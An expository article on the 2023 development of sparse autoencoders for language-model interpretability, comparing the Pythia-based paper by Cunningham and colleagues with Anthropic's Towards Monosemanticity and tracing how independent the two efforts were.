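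Several coordinates of the residual stream stayed high through whole passages. When Cunningham scored the strongly activating fragments and the random fragments separately, the autoencoder's features beat every baseline on both.

Features that several dictionaries shared scored even higher. Many of them represented very common, simple things, such as the article "a", so they may have scored higher only because autoencoders learn common features most precisely.

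### The autoencoder in the September paper

Cunningham, Riggs Smith and Huben wrote the paper with Aidan Ewart and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey, who had worked on the Conjecture report, supervised the project. They posted the paper on 15 September 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published it in 2024.

Their autoencoder uses one matrix D for both halves:

f = ReLU(Dᵀx + c)

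x̂ = Df

The columns of D are the feature directions, each of length one, and c holds one bias per feature. The autoencoder has tied weights, meaning that it uses the same direction to detect a feature and to represent it. Cunningham and colleagues chose this because they expected separate directions for the two roles to be nearly the same. It also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret.

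With tied weights of fixed length, the encoder can't screen out weak noise without also understating strong signals. In practice the biases came out negative, so each one acts as a threshold. If a feature's bias is −0.5 and the activation is 2d, the encoder returns 1.5, and the reconstruction is too short by a quarter. If the encoder and decoder had separate matrices, the encoder could make up for this by using a longer row.

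The team mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They ran Pythia on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and saved the activations at one layer. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, with one to three passes over the data. Each run took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card.

On Conjecture's artificial data, the autoencoder had recovered the true features within a distinct range of penalty weights. On Pythia, by contrast, raising the penalty reduced the number of active features and steadily worsened the reconstruction, with no bend in the curve to mark a best setting. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. If so, the features researchers find depend partly on the penalty weight they choose.

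### Scores against other methods

For the main comparison, the team scored 150 features per method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. The autoencoders had twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The team compared them with four other sets of directions:

- the individual coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which are at right angles to one another and capture as much of the variation in the data as possible
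- the directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the values are as far as possible from a bell curve

PCA and ICA can't find more directions than there are dimensions, so neither can undo superposition completely. ICA is still a strong alternative to sparse autoencoders because it finds directions whose values don't follow a bell curve. The combined interference from many overlapping features roughly follows a bell curve, so a direction that departs from that shape is more likely to match a single feature.

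In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than all four alternatives. By layer 4, they scored about the same as ICA's directions, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely better than the alternatives. ICA did this well even though it ran too slowly to use more than about 4 million activations.

Individual features' scores also vary widely around the averages. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which is in arbitrary order. The five scores range from −0.11 to 0.57 and average 0.31. One of the five, which GPT-4 described as firing on legal terms and court cases, scored only 0.19.

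The decline could mean that autoencoders work less well in later layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring procedure might also be responsible. Later features can build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and some are easier to describe by the tokens they make more likely than by the text that activates them, but GPT-4 was given only the activating text. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

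Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. The team also made PCA and ICA sparse by allowing only a fixed number of their directions to be active at once, matched to the average number of active features in an autoencoder. This narrowed the gap only slightly.

Dictionary size had little effect on interpretability scores, even when the dictionary had fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. High scores are therefore weak evidence for superposition, since an autoencoder can get them without finding more features than dimensions. Larger dictionaries are still useful because they reconstruct more of the activation with equally interpretable features.

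### Changing a prediction

To test whether the features affect predictions, Cunningham and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob".

They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in the text, the model should predict "Vanessa". The experiment asked how few features they had to copy from the Vanessa run to get that prediction in the Bob run. They carried it out in layer 11 of Pythia-410M, near the middle of its 24 layers:

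1. They ran the model on the Vanessa text and saved its final predictions and the strength of every feature at every token.
2. They ran it on the Bob text as far as layer 11 and computed the feature strengths there.
3. They chose a set of features F, changed their strengths to those from the Vanessa run, and let the model finish.
4. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the Vanessa run, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

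If fⱼ is a feature's strength in the Bob run and gⱼ its strength in the Vanessa run, the edited activation is

x′ = x + Σ (gⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers only the features in F. Suppose one feature stood for Bob and had strength 3 in the Bob run, and another stood for Vanessa and had strength 3 in the Vanessa run. The edit would subtract 3 times the first direction and add 3 times the second. Everything else in the activation would stay as it was, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

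An automatic search ranked the features by how much patching each one moved the predictions toward the target, averaged over 50 examples. The team ran the same search on PCA's directions. The autoencoder's features needed fewer patches and smaller edits to bring the predictions equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the penalty.

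However, patching every feature didn't take the model all the way to the target, because some of the information about the name was in the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. The remaining gap was larger when the sparsity penalty was stronger. PCA has no such limit, since its full set of directions reconstructs the activation exactly.

PCA was also a fairly weak baseline, because it isn't designed to find directions with separate effects. The team didn't test ICA here, although it had been the strongest alternative in the earlier scoring. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) propose a harder comparison, against dictionaries that researchers build for a specific task using knowledge of the concepts involved.

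### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

Cunningham and colleagues found the paper's best-known example, the apostrophe feature, by giving the model a sentence ending in "Dave" and an apostrophe and looking at which features fired most on the apostrophe. The strongest mainly responded to one coordinate of the residual stream that takes unusually large values. The next fired on apostrophes after O, as in "O'Brien" and "o'clock". They chose the third, which helps the model predict an "s".

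For comparison, they looked for the single coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Its extreme values fell largely on apostrophes, but its middle and lower values fell mostly on other tokens. The feature was much more specific to apostrophes, though comparing one hand-picked feature with one coordinate can't show how common such features are. The plots they used also favour simple examples, because they work only for features that fire on a small set of tokens, such as full stops, line breaks or the word "the".

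The dictionary had at least four features for apostrophes in different contexts. Looking back on the Conjecture report, Sharkey wrote that autoencoder features are probably too fine-grained and may not match the units the model uses.

The other case study traced a circuit. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the team picked a feature that fires inside parentheses and predicts a closing parenthesis. They took 20 passages in which it fired at half its maximum strength or more. They removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and measured how much the parenthesis feature's activation fell. They repeated this for the most important features, working back through the layers.

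The result is a tree of features that feed into the prediction. The earlier features respond to things that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and certain phrases. The logit lens had failed on the MLP features in July, but it worked for the feature at the end of the tree, whose top tokens were all forms of the closing parenthesis. The example shows that a feature in the last layer can have a clear meaning, even though features there scored hardly better on average than those from other methods.

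The tree may be incomplete because removing features one at a time can miss redundant causes. If either of two features is enough to activate a third, removing just one of them changes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to find connections without running any text, by passing feature directions from layer 4 through the next MLP layer and comparing the results with layer 5 features. They found no meaningful matches.

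### What the autoencoders missed

In the paper, replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40, adding about 0.47 to the average loss per token. This is a larger effect than Riggs Smith had suggested in July, when describing the residual-stream features as a faithful representation of the data with little effect on perplexity. The features may be easy to read, but the model used information that they left out. Cunningham and colleagues suggested training future autoencoders to preserve the model's output as well as the activation.

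The method did worst in the MLP layers. Many of the features there were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, except in the early layers. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score, which left fewer usable features than neurons. In the residual stream, dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before any features died.

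Many MLP features died even without the sparsity penalty, so the penalty wasn't the main cause. Cunningham and colleagues blamed the shape of the MLP activations. Each neuron's activation function suppresses negative values, which leaves much of the space empty, and a feature whose direction points into an empty region almost never fires. Using separate matrices for encoding and decoding kept more features alive, and the team planned to restart dead ones during training. But in September 2023 they still couldn't reliably find more features than neurons in the middle and later MLP layers.

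## What did Anthropic find in its one-layer model?

The Pythia autoencoders had performed worst on MLP layers, which is the kind of layer Anthropic's team set out to explain. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team found several thousand live features in a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and most of these features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. The paper came out just over a year after *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the team had tried several other approaches in between.

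### From sparse models to sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues would have preferred to train a model without superposition, because they could have studied it by reading its neurons, even if it performed badly. They trained language models to keep most neurons inactive, and in the extreme case only one neuron could fire at a time. This removed superposition, since features can't overlap across neurons when only one is active. But they report that the neurons still had several meanings each.

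In Anthropic's example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, the loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the features than when it fires for one. The same comparison applies in a large network if only one neuron fires at a time.

The result depends on the loss. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. With squared error, both arrangements in the example have an average error of ½. A neuron that fires only for A gives no error a quarter of the time and an error of ⅔ otherwise. A neuron that fires for A and B gives an error of ½ every time. Sparse autoencoders minimise squared error plus a sparsity penalty, so Bricken and colleagues expected them to avoid this problem.

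Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two more cases in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. In one sparsely trained model, a neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished between these, but the model still made sensible predictions after each because the residual stream carried the information missing from the MLP layer.

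They then trained a model whose output depended on the MLP layer alone. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". After a weak activation the model predicted words such as "was", and after a strong one it predicted "acy". A single neuron can represent several mutually exclusive meanings this way, each at a different activation strength. Suppose an activation x of 1 stands for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the model gives the three matching tokens the logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The logits are 1, 0 and −3 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 2 when x is 2, and 3, 6 and 7 when x is 3, so the right token always has the highest logit. Chen and Olah thought such a code would be even harder to analyse than superposition.

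The team first tried dictionary learning on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Anthropic described these experiments in January 2024. The features looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, and they raised the score of the right digit. However, the reconstruction error showed no bend that would mark a correct number of features. A good reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. The team couldn't tell whether they had found the network's own features or just clusters of similar images, and they moved on to language models.

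By the time of *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's team was focusing on dictionary learning on trained models but hadn't settled on an algorithm. Classical methods search for the best feature strengths in many steps, and the team worried that this made them powerful enough that they might extract features from the activations that the language model itself can't read. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because its encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer. The team had found sparse autoencoders fragile and sensitive to their settings, but eventually chose them, partly because they can handle billions of activations.

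The team also looked for a number that would show when a dictionary was the right size. They proposed the total information needed to record both the dictionary and the feature strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to record, but it can make the strengths sparser, so that they take less. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, this measure identified the true number of features. On the language model, it didn't track how interpretable the features were, so the team instead read features, counted the live ones and monitored the reconstruction error.

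### The model and its data

Anthropic researchers had already worked out how to analyse a one-layer transformer that has attention but no MLP layer, without interpreting its internal states. Adding an MLP layer makes it impossible to avoid interpreting them. Bricken and colleagues call a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

A one-layer model also takes little compute to train, so the team could train it on far more text than a model of its size would normally get, which they hoped would make its features cleaner. Its MLP layer is the last step before the output, so a feature's effect on each logit is nearly proportional to its activation, and the team could estimate that effect directly from the model's weights. This method had failed for the Pythia MLP features, which had later layers between them and the output. However,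 results from such a simple model might not carry over to deeper ones.

The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. They used this public dataset instead of Anthropic's own data so that others could reproduce the work. They also trained a second copy from a different random initialization to see whether the same features would appear. They then ran the model on 40 million passages and saved the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, or 10 billion vectors in total.

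Each autoencoder trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, just over 8 billion in all, with no repeats. Cunningham and colleagues had used at most 50 million vectors. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features look sharper, though this was a subjective judgment. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, and they studied one with 4,096 in the most detail.

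### Three changes to the autoencoder

Cunningham and colleagues had tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's, and Anthropic's first change was to separate them. An encoder that reuses the decoder's directions confuses features that point in similar directions. For example, the feature directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.87, 0.5) are 30 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, an encoder with tied weights returns 1 for the first and 0.87 for the second. An encoder with its own rows, (1, −1.74) and (0, 2), returns 1 and 0. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, this separate encoder returns 0 and 1.

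With more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder rows removes all the interference, but tilting the rows apart reduces it. For example, the trained autoencoders have three features that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder rows point further apart. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

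The second change was the pre-encoder bias, an offset b that the autoencoder subtracts before encoding and adds back afterwards. With it, the features only have to describe how an activation differs from a typical one. This matters in an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative and so have averages above zero. Without b, some features would have to stay on nearly all the time to represent those averages. Bricken and colleagues added b after tests on artificial data without it failed to identify the true number of features.

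The third change dealt with dead features. A feature that never fires gets no gradient, so ordinary training rarely revives it. The team's remedy, called resampling, works as follows:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find every feature that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, which cover about 100 million activations.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on each of 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
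3. For each dead feature, draw one of these activations with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. Scale the chosen activation to length one and make it the feature's new direction in the decoder.
5. Point the feature's encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and set the feature's bias to zero.
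6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for all the weights and biases that have changed.

Resampling replaces a dead feature with a new one that initially points toward an input the dictionary reconstructs badly. The new feature's encoder row is short, so it fires only weakly at first and barely disturbs the other features. Resampling worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them random new weights, but the loss jumped each time, and resampling too often made training break down.

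In the main dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and rarely made sense. That left 3,636 features, about seven per neuron, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had struggled to get even one per neuron in the later MLP layers.

Bricken and colleagues didn't test each change rigorously, because they had added the changes at different times and the changes can affect one another. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a new training method that keeps only the separate weights. It has no pre-encoder bias and no resampling, and fewer than 1% of features die. The team thought the most important improvement was to stop fixing the length of each direction at one. The new penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, so the autoencoder still can't lower the penalty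 by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.

The pre-encoder bias also helps explain the features that almost never fire. According to the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the sparsity penalty probably suppressed these features before they learned a useful direction. Nearly all their encoder weight is on neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. Subtracting the pre-encoder bias gives those neurons a steady nonzero value, so the weights on them act as an extra negative bias that keeps the feature off.

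### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues examined four features closely, starting with one for Arabic script, in which people write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. They needed a way to recognise such text automatically over millions of tokens, so they computed a score for each string s:

score = ln(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

The score is the natural log of a ratio: how much more likely the string s is in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(Arabic script | s) divided by P(Arabic script). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, so a string made up entirely of Arabic letters scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the team set P(Arabic script | s) to 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a score of about −16, so the score is almost a yes-or-no test. Punctuation in Arabic text wrongly gets the low score because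 other scripts use the same marks.

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, more than 600 times its share of the training data. The percentage rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above a strength of 5. Weak activations are much less specific, but they also affect the output less.

The feature doesn't fire on all Arabic text. Over about 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the score. Other features fire on some of the text it misses. In the passages the team sampled, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", which means "the", and another feature fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature usually fires only on the second, and a different one fires on the first.

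The team first calculated from the weights how the feature changes the likelihood of each output token. The effect is close to zero for most tokens, but high for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of them. The team then removed the feature while the model was reading Arabic text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks also used in other scripts. Holding the feature at its maximum, as described earlier, made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers.

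The team checked whether the autoencoder had just copied a neuron that already stood for Arabic. They looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one that contained Arabic script. The feature's direction has substantial weights on at least 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying this model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. Languages suit superposition well because a passage is usually in only one of them at a time.

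The other three features fire on DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64. Their correlations with similar scores were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38 respectively, but a low correlation doesn't always mean the feature is poor. The base64 score also counts hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate feature. For DNA, the team checked a sample of cases where the feature and the score disagreed. In all but two, the feature had fired on a real DNA sequence that the score missed, for example because the sequence contained spaces.

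Bricken and colleagues say they picked these four features because a computer can easily recognise the text each one responds to. They also found a feature for fantasy games, which would be much harder to test this way.

### How interpretable is a typical feature?

To judge features they hadn't picked by hand, the team turned to blind scoring. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw the tokens that each one made more likely, and text from across its range of activation, which the team had divided into 11 equal intervals. He formed an interpretation and gave up to 14 points:

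- up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well the tokens it made more likely fit it
- up to 3 for how specific it was

He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

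The difference is so large that the small sample hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the only rater was an author. The blinding was also probably incomplete, because someone who knows the model can guess that a unit responding to several unrelated things is a neuron. Later work still supports the result. *Towards Monosemanticity* found features more monosemantic than neurons, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues that found the same.

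Weak activations fit the interpretations less well than strong ones did, both for the Arabic feature and for typical features. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because some learned directions are slightly off. Such a direction still responds strongly to its own concept, but it also responds weakly to others.

Claude's explanations also predicted activations better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same explanations to predict a feature's effect on the output. For each feature, it saw 100 tokens, half of them random and half from those the feature favours most. The team left out the top ten because Claude had already seen them when writing the explanation. Claude had to say which tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

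The output test is better evidence than the activation scores. A model with shuffled weights had higher activation scores than the real one, but it scored no better than chance on the output test. The autoencoder also can't have fitted its features to the output test, because it learns only from activations, not from the output weights.

### How much of the layer do the features explain?

A dictionary could contain thousands of clear features and still leave out much of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. If the model's loss were 3.0 normally and 4.0 without the layer, it would be 3.21 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty than some of the others, recovered 94.5%.

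Anthropic's April 2024 recipe did better. On a one-layer model, again with 131,072 features, it recovered 96.4% with about 39 features active on an average token. Weakening the penalty raised recovery to 98.3%, with about 100 features active, and strengthening it lowered recovery to 91.4%, with about 20 active.

These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because removing the whole MLP layer damages the model so badly that even a poor substitute recovers much of the loss. In their appendix, Bricken and colleagues call the figure an overestimate and mention informal experiments in which a new transformer with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point should take more features than the last. Recovering 79% of the loss also doesn't mean that people understand 79% of the layer, because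 some of the features that contribute to the recovery have no clear meaning.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries add features for new concepts and also divide features from smaller dictionaries into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, which seems to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three for base64, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

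One of the three features fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The two predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature predicts further digits much less strongly. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit won't be a digit.

The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The feature fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, not images or other data. The team had not been looking for this distinction, and a method that tests only for concepts researchers already have in mind would probably have missed it.

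Features for the word "the" split as well. The smallest dictionary has one for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has separate features for "the" in machine learning, where "dataset" and "classifier" become more likely, and for "the" in abstract algebra, where "quotient" and "subgroup" become more likely. Features from a small dictionary can also merge on the way to a larger one, so the pattern isn't a simple tree.

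Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad feature. Features in a cluster may point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. This was a substantial revision of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had pictured features as spreading out to avoid interference. The conjecture would also explain why many features fire on one token wherever it occurs, such as the letter "P" at the start of a word. These features made little sense in an MLP layer, because the model doesn't need an MLP to predict what usually follows a given token. In a larger dictionary, the "P" feature splits into features for "P" in different contexts.

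If the conjecture is right, choosing the exact number of features matters less than it had seemed. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic called dictionary size a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers see the model. A small dictionary can be better for following behaviour over several tokens. In the smallest one, one feature fires on text in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on the underscore and makes capitals more likely. Together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The two features are in the same layer and affect each other only through the text the model writes. Larger dictionaries break such loops into many more parts but reveal narrower ones, including a chain of features that reproduces a stock phrase from software licences.

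Some splits may not reflect anything in the model. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts, and the sparsity penalty may have created some of them. Suppose the model represents "the" by the direction (1, 0) and physics by (0, 1). When both are present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). Reconstructing it with two separate features gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing halfway between them, gives a penalty of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even though the model represents only the two separate ones.

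Bricken and colleagues think the model has combined features, at least to some extent, because such features allow sharper predictions. If "the" and physics were separate features, their effects on the logits could only add up. The model would make every word that tends to follow "the" more likely, along with every word that is common in physics, but it couldn't give an extra boost to the words that follow "the" specifically in physics. The split features do make more specific predictions, but this doesn't show that the model has combined features. A direction that was merely the sum of "the" and "machine learning" would also favour "dataset" and "classifier", because both parts make those words more likely.

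## How independent were the two efforts?

The two papers came out 19 days apart. Bricken and colleagues had trained 90 dictionaries and built an interface for browsing them, so they almost certainly had most of their results before the Pythia paper appeared on 15 September 2023. Neither team can have copied its findings from the other's paper. But both teams had taken the sparse autoencoder from the same earlier report, and they had been in contact for months.

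### The order of events

Anthropic published one set of its informal research notes on 24 May 2023. The next set, *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, covers memorisation in toy models, attention heads and a list of features that would matter for safety, but reports nothing on dictionary learning.

| Date | At Anthropic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* proposes dictionary learning as one of three approaches | |
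| Mid-December 2022 | | Conjecture recovers known features from artificial data |
| January 2023 | Trenton Bricken joins the interpretability team | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge start work on a second, tiny language model |
| 30 April 2023 | | They post the results as slides |
| May 2023 | Notes of 24 May: dictionary learning is the main approach, but the algorithm is undecided | OpenAI publishes its method for scoring explanations |
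| June 2023 | | Cunningham and Riggs Smith repeat Conjecture's experiments (posts of 2 and 16 June) |
| July 2023 | Notes contain nothing on dictionary learning | Posts on features in Pythia-70M and their scores (5 to 17 July) |
| 15 September 2023 | | Pythia paper |
| 4 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | |

Sharkey and colleagues posted their slides about two months after finishing most of the work. They explained in the accompanying post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, that they had found little time for the project.

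The Pythia team worked faster and in public. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* came out two weeks after the team's first post, and a month later, in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, Cunningham invited readers to an open discussion on EleutherAI's chat server. Anthropic's researchers could therefore follow the Pythia results almost as they happened. The Pythia team could read in May that Anthropic was working on dictionary learning, but before October they could see results from its language model only through personal contact.

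### Three kinds of shared discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that more than one person made at about the same time, including the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed. They argued that an invention depends on existing knowledge as well as on the inventor's ability, so once the necessary parts exist, several people may put them together.

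Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. In his account, many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others dropped the same work when they learned that someone had finished first. On this view, who published first matters less than what would have happened if one of the groups had never existed.

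Two groups can arrive at the same result in at least three ways:

- **Independent origin:** each group reaches it without help from the other or from a shared source that supplies it.
- **Common cause:** a shared source gives both groups the problem, the method or both.
- **Exchange:** information passes between the groups while they work.

Similarities between the two efforts can help show whether the groups drew on a common source or exchanged ideas, and the answer may differ for different parts of the discovery. A common source can explain all the similarities only if they already appear in it. If the groups share an unusual choice that nobody had published, they are more likely to have exchanged ideas.

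### A common source for the method

Neither team claims to have invented the method alone. Cunningham and colleagues write that the Conjecture report motivated their work and that they build on it. Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to Conjecture's. Robert Huben, a member of the Pythia team, compared the two papers in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), three days after Anthropic's came out. He wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, though he didn't know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic.

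Conjecture's researchers said they looked for a method because of Anthropic's recent results on superposition. They published their work early and in rough form so others could build on it in parallel.

Anthropic had another route to the method through Trenton Bricken. He had not yet joined Anthropic when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked him for comments on their December 2022 report, so the acknowledgement doesn't show early contact between Conjecture and Anthropic. *Trenton Bricken CV* lists him as a Harvard doctoral student who was a visiting researcher at Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023 and then became a resident at Anthropic. At Berkeley he worked with Bruno Olshausen, who had applied dictionary learning to photographs with David Field in 1997.

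Bricken already knew people at Anthropic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled meeting Tristan Hume, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, by chance at a conference. Bricken was working on sparsity in neural networks, and Anthropic was trying to make neurons fire more sparsely. He sent Hume drafts of his paper, and their conversations led to the residency. He said his research and the Anthropic team's had run in parallel.

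Conjecture had also drawn on Bricken's work. It tried using noise instead of a sparsity penalty, following a 2022 paper in which Bricken and others found that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features.

Bricken was the first at Anthropic to implement sparse autoencoders for dictionary learning, and he argued for using them. By then he had commented on Conjecture's report, but he had also studied sparse coding with one of the field's founders. Either experience could have led him to propose the method, and the published record doesn't show which mattered more.

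The parts of the method predated both teams' work. Bricken and colleagues cite Subramanian and others, who had already used a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. At Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge cite Whittington and others, who showed in 2022 that autoencoders can recover true features under constraints that include sparsity. They had also talked to a couple of other researchers working on the same problem. This fits Ogburn and Thomas's account well. The Conjecture report was new in showing that a very simple autoencoder could recover more features than there were dimensions, and in making a first attempt to use one on a language model.

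### Contact during the work

By May 2023, Anthropic and the researchers who wrote the Conjecture report were exchanging information. In its notes that month, Anthropic thanked Sharkey and his co-authors for helpful comments on its plans for dictionary learning. It also used their measure of feature recovery, the MMCS, in its experiments on artificial data. Sharkey later supervised the Pythia paper, so he had links to both projects.

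Cunningham and Riggs Smith knew by 2 June that Bricken had repeated Conjecture's artificial-data experiments at Anthropic. Huben believed that both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work. If he was right, they were probably surprised months before the papers were published.

The acknowledgments show further contact between the two groups before publication. Adam Jermyn, who rated the features for Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on an earlier version of the Pythia paper. Anthropic's team thanks Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Ewart, who wrote the Pythia paper with Sharkey, for detailed comments on its own paper.

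The two teams also had some contacts in common. Both papers thank Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing of OpenAI, who had helped develop the scoring method that both teams used. Anthropic discussed preliminary results with several outside researchers and invited them to publish comments alongside the paper. One was Neel Nanda, who contributed a replication on a different one-layer model. He was outside the company by then but had co-authored an earlier paper with its interpretability researchers.

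Acknowledgments show who read a draft, not what changed as a result. The designs of the autoencoders give some indication of how much the teams influenced each other:

| | Conjecture | Pythia team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Separate matrices | Mostly one shared matrix | Separate matrices |
| Offset b | No | No | Yes |
| Dead features | Counted | Left alone | Restarted during training |
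| Main target | MLP layers | Residual stream | MLP layer |

All three designs use a ReLU, a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty. The two later teams changed Conjecture's design in different ways. The most distinctive element that both papers have and the Conjecture report lacks is automatic scoring, which OpenAI had published in May. These common sources explain the shared parts of the method well, and there is no obvious technical trick that one team must have learned privately from the other.

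The Pythia team planned to restart dead features, and Anthropic did so. This is a possible exception, but it's weak evidence of exchange because restarting them is a natural response to a problem both teams had.

Outsiders' published work influenced Anthropic's paper. Bricken and colleagues added the offset after tests prompted by observations from Marius Hobbhahn, an outside researcher who had extended Anthropic's work on toy models. They also suggest that their cluster of features that almost never fire could partly explain why Huben had reported in June that features either closely matched a feature in another dictionary or hardly matched at all. They use feature splitting to explain the many single-token features that Riggs Smith had found in Pythia's residual stream.

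These examples concern training details and the interpretation of results. The features themselves came from different models, different layers and separately trained autoencoders, so the experimental results were the part of the work closest to independent. But the teams knew of each other's work and may have known what kinds of features to expect.

### How the teams assigned credit

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They call the Pythia work a "parallel investigation" by colleagues, with themes very similar to their own, and cite each of the team's interim posts as well as the finished paper. They write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". By its own account, Anthropic had been exploring this approach as only one of several.

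Anthropic's history of the method has two weak points. Anthropic describes Conjecture's six-layer language model as having one layer. It also writes that *Toy Models of Superposition* motivated the Pythia work, while Cunningham and colleagues name the Conjecture report as their motivation. Both can be true, because *Toy Models* led to the Conjecture report, which led to the Pythia paper. Anthropic leaves the Conjecture report out of its first sentence on the subject but mentions it a few lines later.

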